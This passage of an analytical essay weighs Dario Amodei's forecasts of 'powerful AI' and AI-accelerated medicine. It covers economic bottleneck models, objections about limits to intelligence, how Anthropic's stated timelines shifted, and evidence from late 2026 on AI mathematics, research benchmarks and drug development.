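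Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into physical work, such as moving materials or performing surgery, and intelligence work, which people or AI can do remotely. Intelligence helps people use their hands and machines well, but once they are using them as well as possible, more intelligence adds nothing. The formula for total output is:

*Y* = [*τP*^ρ + (1 − *τ*)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*P* is physical capacity, *I* is intelligence, and *τ* is the weight given to physical capacity. The exponent ρ sets how easily intelligence and physical capacity can replace each other. If ρ is below zero, the two are complements, and output levels off when only one grows. Nobody has measured ρ directly for intelligence and physical work, so Kording and Marinescu use a figure for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which puts ρ at about −0.67.

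Simpler numbers show the effect. As an illustration, and not the paper's own calibration, let ρ be −1 and *τ* be one half. The formula becomes *Y* = 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*), with these results:

| Intelligence (*I*) | Output if *P* = 1 | Output if *P* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 6.67 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.52 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 10.00 |

With *P* fixed at 1, multiplying intelligence by ten raises output by only 82%, and no amount of intelligence can raise output above 2. If biology research worked this way, a shortage of laboratories and equipment would prevent a tenfold acceleration no matter how many geniuses were available.

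Amodei would reply that *P* does not stay fixed, because he expects intelligence to get around the other factors over time. In the illustration, output can reach ten times its starting level only if physical capacity grows more than fivefold. Kording and Marinescu cite figures showing that US capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate, it would take about 48 years to grow fivefold. The price of industrial robots fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 over 30 years, and the decline is slowing.

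Biology could do better than the economy as a whole. It is a small part of the economy, so it could draw money and equipment from elsewhere, and a new method can multiply what each laboratory achieves. The price of reading a genome fell about 140,000-fold in 20 years, though the price of writing DNA has stalled. Amodei's reply holds only if there are more successes like sequencing and they come early enough in his 5 to 10 years to help with the rest.

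Kording and Marinescu also report an estimate that research productivity, or progress per researcher, falls by 8 to 10% a year across all fields. If it kept falling by 8% a year, maintaining the same pace of progress would take about 65 times as many researchers after 50 years. Amodei's calculation leaves out this decline, although he believes that scientists who were better at connecting existing knowledge could make hundreds of major discoveries. Millions of AI researchers might still be enough, but some of the extra labour would go into overcoming harder problems rather than speeding up progress.

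Their evidence about AI itself is weaker. They cite a survey from late 2024 in which generative AI saved workers 1.4% of their time on average. That shows how little chatbots had changed ordinary work by then, but it is weak evidence about systems that can run a research project.

A separate economic objection is that businesses adopt AI slowly. Amodei associates this kind of doubt with the economist Tyler Cowen, whose blog Marginal Revolution linked to the essay and quoted its passage on marginal returns in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, argued that businesses still cannot work out how to fit AI into their work, and that much of the value yet to come from AI lies in using technology from the last two years. If so, ordinary business use may be worth more to AI companies than research, and may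 compete with biology for computing power.

Amodei replies that medicine is unusual because doctors and patients generally use new treatments once they exist. McCarty uses an example from farming to show that social barriers can still limit access. Scientists developed a rice that survives up to two weeks of flooding, but many farmers could not get the seeds at first because others refused to trade with certain castes or communities. This is a stronger objection to Amodei's hopes for poor countries than to his central claim, which concerns inventing treatments. But laboratories and regulators could delay invention too if they are slow to change how they work.

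### A ceiling on intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, suggested in March 2026 that there may be little room for improvement above human intelligence. In posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. Chollet accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can get most of these from tools.

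Smith had raised a similar possibility a year earlier. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even a perfect mind can extract only what the data contain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance plays too large a part. On this view, AI could be far better than people at mathematics but hardly better than a thoughtful person at many other tasks.

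Amodei had already accepted that chaos and missing data limit what intelligence can do. His argument about biology needs AI that is somewhat better than a Nobel Prize winner and can run in very large numbers, so it would mostly hold even if AI could become only slightly smarter than the best humans. That limit would weaken the LessWrong critics' argument more, because they expect AI to become radically smarter. Under such a limit, self-improvement might make AI cheaper and more plentiful without making it much more intelligent.

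Smith gives three reasons why AI could still transform productivity. The first is that AI can be copied. People can build more data centres whenever they choose, but they do not know how to raise birth rates much. The second is that AI could learn practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. The skill is spread among many employees, who cannot fully explain it. Smith thinks AI could learn such techniques from sensors and recordings, and suggest improvements. In a laboratory, similar methods might help catch problems like the leaking gasket.

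Smith's third, more speculative reason is that nature may contain patterns too complicated for a person to grasp but regular enough for AI to use. Language models, for example, use patterns in language that researchers never managed to reduce to simple rules. If cell behavior follows such patterns, AI might learn to predict and control cells before anyone fully understands them. It would still need data about how cells change over time, which McCarty says biologists lack.

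Another objection is that a million copies of one model have the same training and may share the same blind spots, so the hundredth copy assigned to a problem could add much less than the hundredth scientist would. In the essay, Amodei suggests training some groups of copies for particular tasks, which might help, but he does not consider how much their ideas would differ.

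## The 2026 forecast compared with AI in December 2026

### From an earliest date to an expected one

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might also take much longer. He gave 2026 as the earliest date without saying how likely it was or which year he thought most likely, so his statement will still be true if 2026 ends without powerful AI. He and Anthropic later made more definite forecasts.

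In February 2025 Anthropic restated the date after a summit of governments and AI companies in Paris. The next month Anthropic (2025) repeated it in a submission to the White House's science office, which it summarised on its website. Amodei returned to the subject in 2026 in his January essay on AI's risks, a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

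| Date | Statement | Wording | Period it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Paris | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | 2026 to 2030 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 at the earliest |
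| March 2025 | Anthropic, web summary | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei, risk essay | "as little as 1–2 years away" | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest |
| February 2026 | Patel interview | "one to two, maybe more like one to three" | Early 2027 to early 2029, at even odds |
| June 2026 | Amodei, policy essay | likely if scaling continues "for only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

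The biggest change came in the web summary, where Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, although the essay gives only an earliest date. In the submission, Anthropic was more careful about the year but stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic also relaxed the definition. Amodei had required the AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners, but Anthropic required only abilities "matching or exceeding" theirs and left out the millions of copies and their speed.

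Amodei gave probabilities in only one of these statements, the February interview with Patel. He was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half was the chance that AI would never fully master tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. His forecast of one to three years was a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing". He remembered his 2024 forecast as "2026, maybe 2027" and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

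Amodei therefore described powerful AI as one to two years away in both January and June 2026. Five months is too short for this to mean much, and the June sentence is about when powerful AI becomes likely, not the earliest it could arrive. Still, he would be unlikely to have put it that way if he had expected powerful AI by December. His colleagues' forecasts were not much bolder. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, thought it more than 60% likely that an AI would train its own successor from start to finish by the end of 2028. A country of geniuses ought to be able to do that, so Clark's forecast left a substantial chance that it would not exist before 2029.

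### A version of the forecast that can fail

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable. Greenblatt said a system with the properties Amodei described would be able to take over three kinds of work: all or nearly all of AI research, nearly all of the scientific research that people at a given company or laboratory could do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. Under this test, the prediction fails if AI is obviously incapable of any of these at the start of July 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic had never given a probability, so Greenblatt assumed that it meant about 50%, and noted that a well-judged 50% forecast is often wrong.

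July 2027 is a long time to wait, so Greenblatt also worked out what should happen on the way. The method was to take a published scenario called *AI 2027* and compress its timeline to 60% of its length, which gives these milestones for powerful AI in March 2027:

- By September 2026, AI usually completes engineering tasks inside an AI company that would take a decent engineer many months, and research engineers work about five times as fast as they would without it.
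- By December 2026, AI can do all or nearly all research engineering by itself.

On unaided work, AI is far behind this schedule. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The milestone was about tasks that take many months. AI compares better on speed, as Anthropic's staff have informally reported working about twelve times as fast. A researcher with many agents can get much more done despite the failures by discarding them and keeping the successes. But agents that need a person to do this sorting do not yet meet Amodei's description of a "country of geniuses".

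### The six properties today

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI is close to Amodei's threshold. His definition requires that the system "can prove unsolved mathematical theorems", and AI has now proved some of the most famous ones. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

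The proof of the fluid-flow result is correct, but credit for it is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters here because Amodei's argument about biology needs AI that has ideas, and it is unclear whether the agents had this one or only carried it out.

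In other fields AI looks much less like a Nobel Prize winner. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to identify the important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. Epoch's staff are skilled, but the standard it expects of them is well below the one in Amodei's definition.

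AI can solve a Millennium problem and still fail at a research group's ordinary work. In February, Amodei would have explained this by saying that mathematics is easier to train on because a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody can check automatically whether a report has emphasised the right things. That explains much of the difference, but not all of it. People can test code by running it, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, compared with 79% at monitoring training runs.

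Writing is the hardest ability to judge. The definition requires "extremely good novels", and reasonable readers could disagree about whether an AI-written novel meets that standard. Amodei told Patel that novels are among the tasks where he was least sure of success. Epoch found that models struggle to pick out what matters, which is a bad sign for long writing of any kind, but the finding comes from research tasks, not fiction.

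The definition also requires AI to be more skilled than the most capable humans at everything a person can do through a computer. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's first model that could operate a computer scored perhaps 15% on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, and that the score had reached 65–70% by February 2026. He thought unreliability was still limiting real use. A model that succeeds at 70% of individual steps would complete ten in a row less than 3% of the time if the failures were independent and it could not correct them. Later models are better, but Epoch's results suggest that they still fall short of good employees, let alone the best.

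Patel raised the related problem that his video editors learn his audience's tastes over many months, and he could not teach a model in the same way. Amodei replied that a model can take in days' worth of human learning by reading it all at once, that this might be enough for a country of geniuses, and that there was "a good chance" of solving learning on the job within a year or two. The closest the definition comes to mentioning such learning is that the AI should work "in the way a smart employee would". An AI that never learned on the job might or might not meet the definition, depending on how much weight one gives that phrase.

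Amodei's definition also requires AI to work for hours, days or weeks without supervision. AI has done this at least once, on an extremely difficult problem, in the 88-hour search for the fluid-flow proof. Yet OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon. The definition sets no success rate, so AI already meets this requirement if one success is enough, but not if it has to be as dependable as a smart employee.

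The requirement about laboratory equipment is loose in another way. The AI must be able to control tools and robots through a computer, but the requirement doesn't specify how well or how many. A model that sends a command to a single instrument would qualify, but the biology argument depends on a model that can run a whole experiment and notice when a gasket leaks. In the biology result described below, Claude helped scientists with a cancer therapy, which is useful but much less than running a laboratory.

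The remaining property is the number of copies. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years' work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. Ten thousand is only one-hundredth of a million, so the group is the size of a large research institute rather than a country. But the number of copies depends mostly on how many chips a company is willing to use, and AI models already read far faster than people. The agents also show that AI can work in very large groups on one problem. Numbers, speed and cooperation are probably the properties closest to being settled, even though nobody has shown a million copies doing research.

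Whether powerful AI has arrived depends on how strictly one reads the definition. A lenient reader could say that the theorems are enough. The stricter reading is more faithful to the essay, because Amodei asks for all six properties together and for superiority in "most relevant fields". The evidence from Epoch and OpenAI indicates that AI does not yet meet that standard. In February Amodei gave Patel a simpler test, saying that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it. "We don't have that now," he said. He does not appear to have announced its arrival since, and a Fortune headline on 4 November still described it as something he "wants".

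AI companies have stronger models than the ones they have released, so outsiders might learn late that a model had crossed the threshold. Greenblatt foresaw this difficulty. It is a reason to be cautious about the exact date, though a model that could run most scientific research would be hard to hide for long.

### Early evidence from biology

The most interesting result so far is a molecular machine that may work as a gene editor. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported in September that Claude had discovered it. Amodei's argument depends on discoveries of this kind, which he had been slightly unsure about seven months earlier. But CRISPR took decades to become a tool, and one candidate is no evidence that such discoveries are now ten times as frequent.

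Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, also reported that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had helped scientists shrink components of a cancer therapy by 70% while making cells ten times as active. This is a different measure from the tenfold speedup in the essay, and more active cells do not yet mean healthier patients. The 89% cut in document review time makes review about nine times as fast. If review took up a tenth of the time in a drug programme, the whole programme would become about 9% shorter.

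Gains like these come first for drug companies that work with AI labs because the gains don't depend on trial results, so the companies can act on them sooner (Ellis-Taitt, 2026, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*). For the same reason, the gains are poor evidence about whether AI produces better medicines.

Trials would be better evidence, but there is little of it. PharmaVoice names rentosertib, a drug candidate for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine designed with AI, as an early success, but adds that much of AI's future role in the life sciences "still remains theoretical". Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-design spinout, raised $5 billion in November and has not begun a human trial, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The same article quotes Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff,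 as saying that AI is "creeping into everything we are doing every day". Pfizer hopes to double the number of promising drugs that succeed in late-stage testing, which would be a great achievement for a drug company but far less than a tenfold acceleration.

None of this can confirm or refute the central claim yet. Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI "the starting gun" in his conversation with Patel, and the 5 to 10 years begin only then. Even someone who counted OpenAI's September 2026 result as the start would have to wait until at least September 2031 to judge the claim, and a drug that AI invented in September 2026 would not have had time to go through trials. Slow progress before powerful AI arrives is not evidence against the forecast, and fast progress is only weak evidence for it, because it shows that AI can speed up particular steps but not what will happen to the slow ones.

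Drug approval, one of those slow steps, has become a more visible problem for Amodei. In 2024 he assumed that a very effective drug would need a few attempts of about a year each. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe. He still expects stronger drugs to need smaller trials, but he warned that "without reforms, AI will simply jam or overload this system." He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, data in place of some control-group patients, and early biological signs of success in diseases that develop slowly. The one-year attempts in the original essay depend partly on governments changing their rules.

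### "Less than a decade", or fifteen years

Amodei made his boldest medical prediction in November 2026, in the video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing. TechSpot quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In another video, which Torres quotes alongside it, he sounded much less certain. He hoped people would come to think of these diseases as they now think of smallpox, and said it might take "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly". Together, the two statements imply that these diseases could end between 2031 and 2041.

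The investor video leaves out the condition that the essay's timetable depends on. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed this out and added that the essay had set different goals for each of the four diseases. If powerful AI arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028, as the June essay suggests, the forecast's 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038. Fifteen years covers that whole range, while "less than a decade" covers most of it but not the end, and only if the AI arrives on time.

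"Relics of the past" is also a stronger claim than the essay made. The essay's central claim was about inventing treatments, and it predicted that cancer cases and deaths would fall by at least 95%. A disease becomes a relic only after the treatment has reached nearly everyone who needs it. Amodei recognizes this. He told Patel that the COVID vaccine took a year and a half to reach people, and that the world has had a polio vaccine for 50 years and is still trying to eliminate polio in the remotest parts of Africa.

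Scientists and drug executives reacted badly. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, collected comparisons of Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood tests that did not work. Marcus argued that cancer is many diseases and will take more than a decade to eradicate, and called the prediction about mental illness "absolute fantasy". The comparison is unfair in one important way, because Holmes lied about a product already on sale, while Amodei is making a forecast that anyone can doubt. But he made it to people deciding whether to buy shares, without the caveats he gave readers in 2024.

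The objection about trials is more substantial. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review says that new drugs typically spend seven years in human testing, so curing humanity's ills within a decade is impossible. This is too strong for a single drug, since one that entered trials by late 2029 could finish by late 2036 even at the usual pace. But if the first drug fails, a second seven-year attempt would bring the total to 14 years, nearly all of the 15 that Amodei allowed in his more cautious video.
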